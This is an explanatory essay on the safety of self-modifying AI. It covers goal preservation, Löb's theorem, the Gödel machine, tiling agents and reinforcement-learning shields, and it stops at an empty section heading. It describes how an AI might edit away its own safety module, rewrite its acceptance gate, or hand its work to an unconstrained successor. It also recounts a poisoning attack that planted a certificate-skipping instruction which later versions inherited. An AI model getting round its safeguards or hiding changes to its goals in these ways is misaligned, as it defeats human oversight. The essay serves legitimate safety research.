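# Restricting the behaviour of self-modifying AI as an alternative to proving value alignment

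## What a self-modifying AI is and what it could mean to make one safe

A self-modifying AI is an AI system that can change whatever determines its own behaviour, such as its program code or the numbers it acquired in training. Programmers make these changes to ordinary software, but a self-modifying system can make some of them itself. If people test the first version and find it safe, they still need a reason to believe that every later version will be safe too.

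In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His approach to safety depended on the machines' purposes. He said the important thing would be to "give them the aim of serving human beings". The passage appears in *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a 2013 post on the discussion forum LessWrong.

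Good wanted a property that researchers now call value alignment, which means that an AI pursues what its designers, or humanity, would want it to pursue. A system that rewrites itself also needs goal preservation, so that each new version pursues the same goals as the version that made it. Proving either is hard, and some researchers would rather rely on restrictions, which limit what a system may do or how it may change, regardless of what it values.

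### What can change

Self-modification is any change that an AI system makes to its own code, weights, memory or tools, or to its rules for accepting further changes. A coding agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out software tasks, has all five.

The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to an input. The code is the ordinary program that feeds the model text, runs its commands and determines when a task is over. The memory might be a file of notes that the agent saves after one task and reads before the next. Its tools might include a search engine and a script it wrote for itself earlier.

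These changes differ a lot in how easily a person can inspect them. A reviewer can read an edited line of code, but nobody can read ten million tiny adjustments to the weights in the same way. A memory note that the tests are slow and not worth running would alter every later task, even though a memory note looks like the most harmless of these changes.

A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed self-modification. For example, an agent might try each proposed edit on a hundred practice problems and keep the edit if it solves more of them than before. This gate is itself code, so the agent may be able to edit it too. If the agent swaps in easier problems, its behaviour today may not change at all, but every future edit will be judged by a different test. Systems that can rewrite their own gates therefore need to be considered separately from those that cannot.

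### Why the boundary is blurred

It is hard to define what a ban on self-modification would cover. An outright ban would be convenient because a fixed program is easier to reason about, clumsy edits cannot break it, and malicious edits cannot remove its safety features.

Take learning. Engineers could freeze the code and let the system add only to a database of useful reasoning methods, which the frozen code looks up and applies. No line of the program ever changes. But if an entry in the database can be any program at all, then the frozen code is only an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Write U for the interpreter, p for an entry and x for an input. Then

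U(p, x) = p(x) for every program p.

Whoever writes p decides how the whole thing behaves, and freezing U has restricted nothing.

The engineers could tighten this freeze by allowing only certain kinds of entry, much as a proof checker accepts only valid steps. The filter would allow a method such as "if P is at least 90% likely, work out how likely Q is given P", but not one that arbitrarily sets the probability of P to zero. This version of the freeze does restrict the system, though very little of the restriction comes from the frozen code and most comes from the filter. People disagree about whether a system could become highly capable under such a filter.

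A related argument holds that any system able to perform arbitrary calculations can already turn itself into anything. That is too quick. A web page can perform arbitrary calculations, and it could even compute what some quite different browser would do, but it cannot replace the browser it runs in unless someone gives it permission to launch programs. What matters is whether the calculation reaches the outside world. If a system controls its own outputs and copies out whatever a simulated program would have done, then for practical purposes it has become that program, only slower. (A web page can also draw a convincing fake browser and trick the user into installing something. Technical permissions do not help much against that.)

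A system could also get around a ban on self-modification by delegating. Even if the ban covers all five components and the system obeys it to the letter, it can write a new program from scratch, start it on another machine, hand over its tasks and shut itself down, all without editing itself. The term "successor" therefore covers both the system that results from a self-modification and a new system that an AI builds to take over its work. Self-modification can also be spread across several systems. If system A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A, none of the three edits itself, but the group as a whole does.

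A small test by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer falls near the edge of the definition. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking a commercial AI system, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model from scratch as its environment allowed. The system trained a small one from that single prompt, and when Conitzer asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several. The new model was far weaker than the system that trained it and took over none of that system's work, so it was not a successor. However, building a successor would require the same steps, which the system carried out here on a tiny computing budget. Conitzer concludes only that the system could execute these steps, and leaves open whether it could find radically new ideas.

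Recursive self-improvement is repeated self-modification in which each version helps to make the next one more capable. People disagree about how much the AI must contribute for the term to apply. Conitzer asks whether it still fits if humans carry out some of the steps, or if they only supply hardware and approve proposals. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet."

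The partial case is well under way. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by August 2026, up from none in February. To "lead" here means to complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. In November AP (2026) reported the main finding of an outside review, that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. The review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* by the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026), gives outsiders limited means of checking that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

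### The robot, the cake and the puppy

In the comments under *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, argued with a researcher whom the others call Benja about whether a self-modifying AI would need formal proofs about its successors. During the argument, a commenter made the safety problem concrete with a thought experiment about a robot.

In the commenter's thought experiment, an AI controls a robotic arm inside a box that holds cooking tools, the ingredients for a cake, and a big red button that kills a puppy. The AI's makers want a cake, preferably a good one, but above all they want the puppy to live. So they add a "puppy safety module", which vetoes any course of action proposed by the planning part of the AI if there is a non-negligible probability that the button will be pressed. Where the module cannot predict well, it errs on the side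 of caution. For instance, it will not let the arm throw a tool against the wall, because the tool might bounce onto the button. The commenter also rules out ordinary defects by stipulating that the goddess Athena has debugged the module and checked the compilers, the operating system and the hardware.

So far, the puppy seems most likely safe, because the arm is the only way to reach the button and the module vets everything the arm does.

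But the cakes are mediocre, and the makers' best learning algorithms barely improve them. Somebody suggests letting the AI rewrite its own code. The planner can now edit a copy of the whole program and eventually replace the original with it. The module must approve these steps like any others, but nothing else limits them. In principle, an edit could alter, bypass or delete the module.

The commenter asked whether this new AI is unsafe for the puppy, or safe but unable to improve itself effectively. One person chose the second option, reasoning that the module's designers had not had self-modification in mind, and doubted that the example helped the discussion. The commenter pressed for reasons with a smaller case, in which the planner proposes to replace bubble sort, a slow sorting method used somewhere in the code, with merge sort, a faster one. The commenter asked whether the module would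 really reject that change and, if it would approve it, whether it would still have to block the changes needed for significant improvement.

The short reply skips a step. Editing a file doesn't press any button, so a module that checks only the immediate physical effects of each step would approve every edit, including the one that deletes the module. The puppy would then be in danger the next time the arm moved. To get the "safe but stuck" result, the module has to predict what the edited program will do. Athena debugged a module for predicting arms and flying spoons, and predicting the behaviour of an unfamiliar program is much harder. If the module does this poorly and vetoes whenever it is unsure, it will veto nearly everything.

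The sorting case falls between these extremes. Both methods return the same ordered list, and a module with the right mathematical tools could prove this and approve the change, provided that nothing else in the robot depends on how long the sorting takes. A new planner, however, is supposed to behave differently in order to make better cakes, so it can't be proved equivalent to the old one. The module would need some assurance that a working veto will still check whatever the new planner proposes before it reaches the arm. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, creates a problem for an AI that reasons that its successor must be safe because the successor will approve only what it can prove safe.

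A gate is sound if it never accepts a bad change, and complete if it accepts every change that isn't bad. The short-sighted module is unsound because it accepts its own deletion. The over-cautious one may well be sound, but it is badly incomplete. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

### Four things to secure

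The robot's makers could focus on its goals, its actions, its changes to itself, or their own ability to notice a failure and stop it.

In the story, the planner's job is to make cake and the module protects the puppy, so the planner need not care about the puppy at all. The makers could instead build a planner that ranks the puppy's life above any cake, and then try to ensure that every rewritten planner keeps that ranking. If this worked, it would also protect against dangers that nobody had listed. For example, a planner with the right goals would shut off the oven if it leaked gas, whereas a veto that covers only the button would do nothing about the leak. But if the first planner's ranking is slightly wrong, preserving it passes the mistake on to every successor.

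Securing the robot's actions means keeping the veto over the arm, whatever the planner's goal. The makers need a safety specification, which is a precise statement of which states or actions count as unsafe. "The button is down" is a very simple example. They also need to intervene early enough. Nothing inside the box can stop a rolling pin once the arm has thrown it, so the veto has to block the throw itself. A shield is a component outside the AI that blocks any action after which nothing could prevent an unsafe state. The puppy module is not a full shield because it is part of the program that the planner can rewrite.

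The makers might therefore restrict the changes themselves. They could require every edit to pass a check, or they could place part of the system off limits. The robot might be free to rewrite its recipes and its planner but not a protected core, made up of the module and the connection that lets the module block the arm. Limits on change usually serve one of the other aims, since a check has to test for something, such as whether the goals or the veto would survive the edit.

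The remaining option assumes that some of this will fail. Someone watches the box, and the makers set a tripwire, a condition that halts the system for examination when it is detected. The tripwire needs to fire early enough for someone to act, such as when the arm comes within thirty centimetres of the button, because a tripwire on the button itself fires when the puppy is already dead. It also has to survive the robot's edits. Even a rewrite of the camera software with no harmful intent could leave the person at the screen looking at a frozen picture. Real overseers have more to watch than one robot arm. Huamani reported that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes oversight of agents' actions among the three things the company wants the public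 to be able to track.

An engineer might use proof for any of these aims, trying to show that a successor keeps its goals, that no edit reaches the protected core, or that the tripwire always fires in time. Makers who give up on proving value alignment may therefore still need difficult proofs. For example, guaranteeing that no rewritten planner will ever find a way around the veto requires reasoning about programs that do not exist yet.

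## The case for proving that every change preserves the AI's goals

The best-known argument for proof comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that improves itself through a billion modifications. If each modification has a small, independent chance of warping the AI's goals, at least one almost certainly will.

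Yudkowsky argued against people who would settle for "heuristic" safety, meaning unproved measures that seemed to have a fair chance of working. In Yudkowsky's view, someone content with a 40% chance of success will never study the design closely enough to discover that the chance of disaster is nearly 100%, not 60%.

In 2013 Yudkowsky made this case to Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who had called the meeting to question MIRI's strategy. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky calls each self-modification "a potentially critical failure" because it changes the code itself rather than adding a fact within fixed algorithms. He did not ask for the same rigour everywhere. A component that suggests proofs can be messy, as long as a checker verifies every proof and the component can't break out and attack the rest of the system.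 The dangerous components are those that directly decide how the system will modify itself, since an error there can change what the system pursues from then on.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that change number i goes wrong with probability εᵢ, independently of the others. The chance that none of n changes goes wrong is

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) ⋯ (1 − εₙ).

If every change carries the same small risk ε of altering the AI's goals, the probability that the goals stay the same through n changes is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−εn). This probability depends on the risk per change multiplied by the number of changes.

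| Risk per change | Number of changes | Chance that none goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | One billion | About 37% |
| One in a million | One billion | About 1 in 10⁴³⁴ |
| One in a thousand | 50 | About 95% |

To keep the total risk over a billion changes to 1%, engineers would need a risk of about one in a hundred billion per change. They could not establish that by testing, because 95% confidence would require about 300 billion trials without a failure, all under the same conditions.

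Yudkowsky accepted statistical reasoning in general. If someone draws 1,000 good items from a barrel whose contents never change, he would trust the next draw. But earlier tests of an AI don't support the same inference once it has become far more capable, because it can now do things that it had no chance to do in them. Yudkowsky called this the problem of context change.

If the changes never stop, any constant risk per change eventually leads to failure. The chance of surviving forever stays above zero only if the εᵢ have a finite sum. Because 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the product (1 − ε₁)⋯(1 − εₙ) is at most e^(−(ε₁ + ⋯ + εₙ)), which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. Conversely, if the sum is finite and no single change is certain to fail, then from some point on the remaining risks add up to less than one half, so the system has a better than even chance of getting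 through all of them. There are only finitely many earlier changes, so they multiply that chance by a fixed positive number.

Making each change safer than the last is not enough. If the risks of successive changes are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving n changes is 1/(n + 1), which is 1% after 99 changes and keeps falling. If the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never drops below one half.

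Yudkowsky hoped that exact methods could keep each change from adding a new, independent risk of failure, because self-modification takes place inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. He did not expect proof to bring the risk to zero. A cryptography researcher in the same discussion recalled a published theorem that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. But a mistake in the proof method is there from the start, so the risk it poses doesn't grow with each change. If there is a 2% chance that the method is flawed, and otherwise every approved change is fine, the system has a 98% chance of surviving ten changes and the same chance of surviving a billion.

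### Few changes, shared failures and rollback

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disputes the figure of a billion changes. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he suggests that the number is in the "tens". Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then its ability to design AI has grown so much that the earlier work is obsolete. Small edits can be held back until together they give a 30% gain, which Christiano estimates reduces the speed by less than a quarter. With 50 changes and a one-in-a-thousand risk for each, the chance that none goes wrong is about 95%, as the table shows.

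Batching does not help by itself, though. A batch of a million edits, each with an independent one-in-a-million risk of failure, still has a 63% chance of containing at least one failure. Batching helps if someone can test the batch as a whole or if the edits tend to fail together, and Christiano expects both.

If failures are correlated, the product is still correct as long as εᵢ is the chance that change i goes wrong given that all the earlier changes went well. The chance of surviving forever is still above zero only if the εᵢ have a finite sum. A badly designed gate might cause failures in the first few changes or not at all, in which case a long run of successes is good evidence that the next change will go well too. Ordinary engineering would then already provide some of what Yudkowsky wanted from proof. The hard case is a flaw that stays harmless until the system reaches some new level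 of ability, because a hundred good changes below that level are little evidence about what happens above it.

A recent experiment supports the premise that a bad change can last. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of improvement. The attackers planted practice tasks that involved self-signed security certificates. The improving agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the check that confirms a website is genuine. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean practice tasks. Because the attack was deliberate, the experiment doesn't measure how often such changes happen by accident.

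Someone who spotted that instruction could have deleted it. If overseers catch and reverse a fraction d of the bad changes before they do harm, the risk per change falls from ε to ε(1 − d). Catching 99% of them cuts a risk of one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, and raises the chance of getting through 50 changes from 95% to 99.95%. Over a billion changes, the chance of survival is still practically zero. If the risks from endless changes add up to infinity, multiplying them all by 0.01 leaves the total infinite, so rollback makes endless self-modification safe only if the fraction of bad changes that overseers miss keeps shrinking fast enough.

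How much slips through depends on the kind of failure. Christiano mainly worries about a bug that subtly changes what a system pursues, giving it a motive to hide the change, while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended. Christiano's Arbital essay treats this as a very specific kind of bug that is probably easy to avoid, because earlier versions can watch their successors at work and one surprise is unlikely to defeat several supervisory systems at once. Yudkowsky's worry about context change applies here too, since the earlier versions would be watching something more capable than themselves. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky has a measured value for ε.

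### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) had already designed a system that changes itself only by proof. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired it.

A Gödel machine starts with a program for acting in its environment, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher. Its designers also write down axioms. These describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's state, what the initial program is, what they know about the environment, and how to score the machine's success. The score, or utility, is typically the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

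u = E[r(now) + ⋯ + r(T)].

The searcher runs small programs that generate proofs. These programs can add only an axiom or a statement that follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference, so every step is valid. They also prepare a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. When the searcher finds a proof that running *switchprog* now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is, the machine runs *switchprog*. The rewrite may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

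If the machine leaves its program unchanged, it keeps searching for rewrites. A successful proof must therefore show that making a rewrite now is better than waiting for a better one, so the machine never accepts a small gain that would prevent a larger one later. Schmidhuber calls the resulting rewrites globally optimal, given the axioms, the machine's resources and its initial search method.

This design also preserves goals in a sense, because the machine scores each rewrite by its present utility function. Before a rewrite could install a different utility function, the searcher would have to prove that the change scores higher under the present one. However, the machine preserves whatever utility function the designers wrote. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A machine with that axiom pursues that pattern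 of bits, regardless of what its designers hoped the bits would indicate.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classes the Gödel machine as a proof-carrying gate, which accepts an edit only with a proof. The gate is sound if the axioms are true. But it is not complete, as Schmidhuber acknowledges, because the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove, whether the axioms are too weak or the proof is too long for the available time and memory. This did not trouble Schmidhuber, who thought humans could not do much either where no proof exists. But engineers adopt unproved improvements all the time, and most of them work.

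### Löb's theorem

The Gödel machine has to predict what its rewritten self will do. Löb's theorem makes this difficult because the rewritten self may also act on its own proofs.

Let S be a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, and let it be strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Logicians can express claims about S's own proofs within S. Write □φ for the claim "S proves φ". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published this result:

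If S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, S can prove "if S proves φ, then φ" only for claims φ that it can prove anyway. A consistent S therefore cannot include the principle that whatever it proves is true. The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which amounts to "if S proves this sentence, then φ".

1. Gödel's method of self-reference provides such a sentence, so S proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ.
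2. Suppose S proves ψ. By step 1, S then proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because it can verify its own proofs. Putting these together, it proves φ. All of this reasoning can take place inside S, so S proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, S proves □φ → φ. With step 2, S therefore proves □ψ → φ.
4. By step 1, that is just ψ. So S proves ψ.
5. Since S proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and step 3 then gives φ.

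Now take the cake-making robot, and suppose it follows a strict rule that it may carry out an action only after proving in S that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same S. Building the successor is itself an action, so the robot needs a proof that this is safe. The natural argument, for any action a, is:

- If the successor does a, then S proves that a is safe. The robot can establish this by reading the successor's code.
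- If S proves that a is safe, then a is safe.
- So if the successor does a, then a is safe.

By Löb's theorem, the robot can use the middle line only for actions that S already proves safe. It would have to check in advance everything its successor might do, which leaves the successor nothing to work out for itself. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. It arises even when the successor is an exact copy of the robot.

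Adding the middle line to S as a new axiom creates a stronger system, S′. A robot that reasons in S′ can approve a successor that reasons in S, but not one that reasons in S′. If the designers add an axiom stating that everything provable in the new system is true, including anything proved using that axiom, then Löb's theorem lets the robot prove any claim, such as that pressing the button is safe for the puppy.

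The obstacle arises even if the successor is simple. It is therefore different from the limit established by Rice's theorem, that no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way.

Limits on time and memory don't remove the obstacle either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose S can show, for all large k, that a claim about k would be true if it had a proof of length at most k. Then such a proof exists for every k above some threshold. In the paper's setting, this result helps a program cooperate with a copy of itself. If the program cooperates only when it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate, then for large enough k both copies find the proof and cooperate.

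### The millionth successor

People who verify software rarely need the middle line of the robot's argument, because they reason about the code itself. For example, if a counter goes down by one on each pass through a loop, and the loop ends when the counter reaches zero, then the program can't run forever. An AI could check its successor in the same way.

Benja Fallenstein, the MIRI researcher whose exchange with Steinhardt produced the robot and the puppy, thought this would not take a self-improving AI far enough. Suppose one AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on up to the millionth. The 999,999th AI designs the millionth using principles that no human understands. The first AI is far less intelligent than its distant descendants and doesn't understand them either, so neither it nor the human designers can check the millionth design line by line. They can hope to prove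 the general claim that each AI in the chain builds only safe successors, which would mean the millionth is safe. To argue like that, the first AI has to conclude that its successor's actions will be safe because its successor will reason correctly, but Löb's theorem blocks this step.

Fallenstein said such an argument would have to cover, for example, a distant descendant of the AI that has whole solar systems of computing hardware and must not accidentally run simulations containing beings who suffer. It is hard to see how a check on loops and counters would extend to that case.

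Fallenstein also thought Steinhardt's suggestion, to accept only edits that come with a proof of safety, relied on the disputed step. Expecting this to work means believing that if there is a proof that an edit is safe, then the edit is safe. Humans can believe this about the AI's logic, but the AI cannot prove it about its own logic, as it would have to in order to approve successors on the same grounds.

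Fallenstein and Nate Soares called reasoning of this kind Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced their paper on how an agent can reason reliably about more intelligent future versions of itself. Similarly, a chess player facing a much stronger opponent can confidently expect to lose without being able to predict the moves.

### Ways around the obstacle

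In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for agents that would approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern could repeat. The simplest workaround is a stack of formal systems in which each one includes the principle that everything provable in the system below it is true. An AI at level 1,000 can approve a successor at level 999, which can approve one at level 998. But every successor reasons in a weaker logic than its parent, when a self-improving AI ought to get better at reasoning, and after a thousand generations no level is left.

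In a cleverer version, all the generations share one formal system, which contains an unspecified finite number κ. When a successor proves a claim about κ, its parent may conclude the same claim about κ − 1. Suppose the claim is that the puppy stays safe for the next κ steps, and that the successor starts work one step after its parent. The successor's guarantee covers κ steps from its own start, and the parent may rely on κ − 1 of them. Together with the step that has already passed, these make up the κ steps the parent needed, so the guarantee doesn't weaken from one generation to the next. But it covers only κ steps, so the method suits goals with a deadline, not goals such as making sure that something happens eventually.

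Fallenstein and Soares discuss a good reason to be wary of such open-ended goals, called the procrastination paradox. An agent has to make sure that someone presses a harmless button at some point, and it may leave this to its successor if it can prove that the button will still get pressed. If it fully trusted its successor's reasoning, it would conclude that the successor will either press the button or prove that a later agent will, so it doesn't need to press the button itself. Each successor reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. An agent needs enough trust in its successors to be able to build them, but not so much that it can put off its work forever.

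A system could also use probabilities in place of proofs. Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can assign consistent probabilities to statements about its own probabilities if its knowledge of those probabilities is allowed an arbitrarily small error. No real computer could run their construction. An engineer could also avoid the problem by never letting the system replace the gate, since the system would then never have to approve a new way of judging its own changes. However, the gate would then never benefit from improvements in the system's reasoning.

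### Does any real AI need this?

Steinhardt found the whole argument too abstract. Human reasoning doesn't seem to run into Löb's theorem, and MIRI had not produced a concrete system that did. The examples Steinhardt knew from AI research and from software verification pointed the other way, because engineers successfully prove things about fairly complex programs all the time. (Steinhardt's own suggestion was that the AI should choose modifications that are easy to reason about.)

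Fallenstein granted part of this. Some toy models ran into the obstacle, but Fallenstein couldn't write down a realistic self-rewriting AI that did, because nobody could then write down any AI with general human-level abilities. Fallenstein also agreed that ordinary human reasoning avoids the obstacle, but doubted that it is reliable enough. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of Steinhardt's own brain trying to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would either end up with different values or stop early because it couldn't reach the confidence each change required. Steinhardt thought some form of reasoning closer to the human kind would likely be safe enough and not subject to Löb's theorem. By then both were relying on intuition, and neither had an example that could settle the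 matter.

Christiano's position is closer to Steinhardt's. People trust their own judgement because of its track record, much as they trust a wise colleague, and they can drop that trust when new evidence comes in. On this view, an AI would estimate the value of building a successor as it estimates anything else. If it shared human values and estimated as well as humans do, it would weigh the risk correctly without any general guarantee about its own logic. Christiano's essay considers the worry that such an AI might be so careful that less cautious competitors overtake it, and replies that an AI with human-level reasoning could itself work on making successors more reliable. This leaves open how to get a first AI that shares human values, a problem Christiano considers a better use of researchers' time.

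*AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016) reports a different objection from Steunebrink, who worked at IDSIA, the Swiss AI lab where Schmidhuber developed the Gödel machine. He argued that proofs start from idealised assumptions that describe the real world inaccurately and incompletely. "We cannot accurately describe the environment in all its complexity," he said, and nobody can foresee every environment the AI will end up in.

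For example, the robot's designers might include an axiom that only the arm can reach the button. If someone later puts up a shelf above the button, every proof remains valid, but a cake tin can still fall on the button and kill the puppy. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's argument in particular, because proof was supposed to replace a fresh risk at every change with a single risk at the start. If each improvement takes the AI into situations that its designers did not anticipate when they chose the axioms, the axioms may prove false in any of them, and each change again carries its own risk εᵢ.

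Steunebrink also argued that Löb's theorem causes a gradual loss of trust, and that finding useful changes that are provably beneficial would take either great foresight or an impossibly long search. The point about search dates from 2016, and better automated theorem provers would weaken it, but they would not fix a false axiom. Steunebrink preferred experience-based AI, which tests small reversible changes against experience.

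### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Work on tiling has continued, relying more on probability and less on proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a property tiles if an agent with that property has no motivation to change it over time. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they try to turn that observation into positive results. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they are in.

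Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that picks a complete plan for all possible situations at once. They assume that the agent's reward depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it computes that behaviour. For any plan that involves self-modification, there is then a plan without it that produces the same behaviour and does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so there is no later decision for it to trust.

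In the most developed theorem by Demski and colleagues, the agent decides one situation at a time. It knows that it will follow the same rule later but not which actions the rule will produce, as Vingean reflection requires. The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation and doesn't set off further self-modifications. The agent must also estimate how good its best future choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice, which the paper compares to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and write that tiling theorems "have a long way to go" before they can give significant practical advice.

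These theorems also address a narrower question than the one Yudkowsky's arithmetic raises, because they cover only whether an agent would want to change itself, and an edit can distort an AI's goals by accident. The model treats two programs with the same outward behaviour as equally good, so an edit that only makes a system faster counts as no improvement, although speed is one of the main reasons to allow self-modification.

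Others now accept the obstacle and seek weaker guarantees. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats full certification of a successor as impossible and requires only approximate trust over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* groups the tiling work with the study of what computers cannot decide. It also shows that if a system improves itself against an imperfect measure of success, its true performance can fall even though its goals never change, which is a concern for anyone relying on goal preservation alone.

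Most people who build self-improving systems evaluate each new version without trying to prove anything about it. Evaluation has its own version of the problem with the millionth successor. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system revises the procedure it uses to improve itself, earlier verification results may no longer hold, and someone has to reassess the tests and safeguards that will govern later changes.

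## The case for limiting what the AI may do, whatever it values

Suppose a robot arm draws its power through a switch that the robot cannot reach, and the switch cuts the power whenever the arm comes too close to a dangerous button. To prove that the arm never presses the button, an engineer needs facts about the arm, the button and the switch, but not about the robot's goals. The proof still holds if the robot rewrites its planner and ends up with different goals.

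A proof of goal preservation has to cover every rewrite of the AI, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle when one version must trust the reasoning of the next. A proof about an outside limit covers any program that might choose the AI's actions, including successors that nobody has designed yet. Yudkowsky's billion modifications then add no risk of breaking the limit, provided that none of them can affect the limit itself. The limit applies to an edited program's actions when it takes them, so nobody has to predict those actions in advance, whereas the safety module inside the cake-making robot had to predict what an edited program would do.

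However, the proof covers only the dangers someone wrote down, so an AI with bad goals can still cause any other kind of harm.

### How a shield works

Engineers have developed this idea most fully for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The system may try a disastrous action just because it has never tried it before. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield between the system and its environment that keeps the system within a safety specification during and after training.

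The engineers write the specification in temporal logic, a formal language that can express "always" and "at the next step". They also write a rough model of the environment that lists every state that could follow each state and action. The model needs no probabilities. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the system chooses actions and the environment, as its opponent, chooses among the possible next states. The safe region W is the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does.

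Write Next(s, a) for the set of states that could follow action a in state s. W is the largest set of safe states such that

for every s in W, there is an action a with Next(s, a) ⊆ W.

In state s, the shield permits exactly those actions a for which Next(s, a) ⊆ W.

To find W, the algorithm starts with every state that isn't itself unsafe. It removes each state where every action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until no such states remain.

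For example, a robot might move along a row of five cells, with a pit in cell 5. "Left" moves it back one cell, or leaves it in place if it is in cell 1. "Right" moves it forward one or two cells, unpredictably, and the robot can't jump over the pit.

| Cell | Where "right" could lead | Does the shield permit "right"? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | No |
| 4 | 5 | No |

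The algorithm starts with cells 1 to 4. It removes none of them, because "left" always keeps the robot in the set, so W is cells 1 to 4. The shield blocks "right" in cell 3 even though the robot might have moved only one cell and stayed safe.

Now suppose the floor slopes so steeply that a robot in cell 4 slides into the pit whatever it does. The algorithm removes cell 4 from W, leaving cells 1 to 3. The shield now has to plan ahead and block "right" in cell 2 as well, since that move might land the robot in cell 4.

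The robot never enters an unsafe state, because it starts in W, every permitted action keeps it in W, and W contains no unsafe states. It also never runs out of permitted actions, because every state in W has at least one. This proof doesn't rely on the robot's rewards, its goals or how it chooses actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action would create a real risk of breaking the specification, whatever the learner did next.

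"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The learner opens and closes the inflow valve and is trained to save energy, although nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. When the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second and there may be no outflow, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank in three seconds. The shield therefore stops the learner from opening the valve above 93 litres. The engineers can work out this limit without knowing anything about energy use, which is the only thing the learner optimises.

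A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or it can replace the learner's choice when that choice is unsafe. In the second case, the learner needs no information about the shield, but it may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training. Years of safe behaviour with a shield are therefore no evidence that the AI would behave safely without one.

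### What the guarantee assumes

The world model has to include everything that could happen. If "right" occasionally moves the robot three cells and the model omits this, the shield will still permit "right" in cell 2, and the robot will eventually land in the pit. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, the system wins automatically if the environment does something the model rules out, so the guarantee lapses as soon as the model turns out to be wrong.

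The specification has to be right too. If cell 1 contains an open drain that nobody listed, the shield will let the robot walk into it.

Finally, the AI must not be able to alter the shield, its sensors or the actuators that carry out its decisions, and it must have no other way to act. For example, a robot could reach cell 5 without the "right" command if it could persuade a passer-by to carry it there. This assumption is especially hard to meet for a self-modifying AI, because a rewrite that adds a new tool also adds actions that the model may not list. The proof assumes, without showing, that the limits survive such rewrites.

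### Limits on language-model agents

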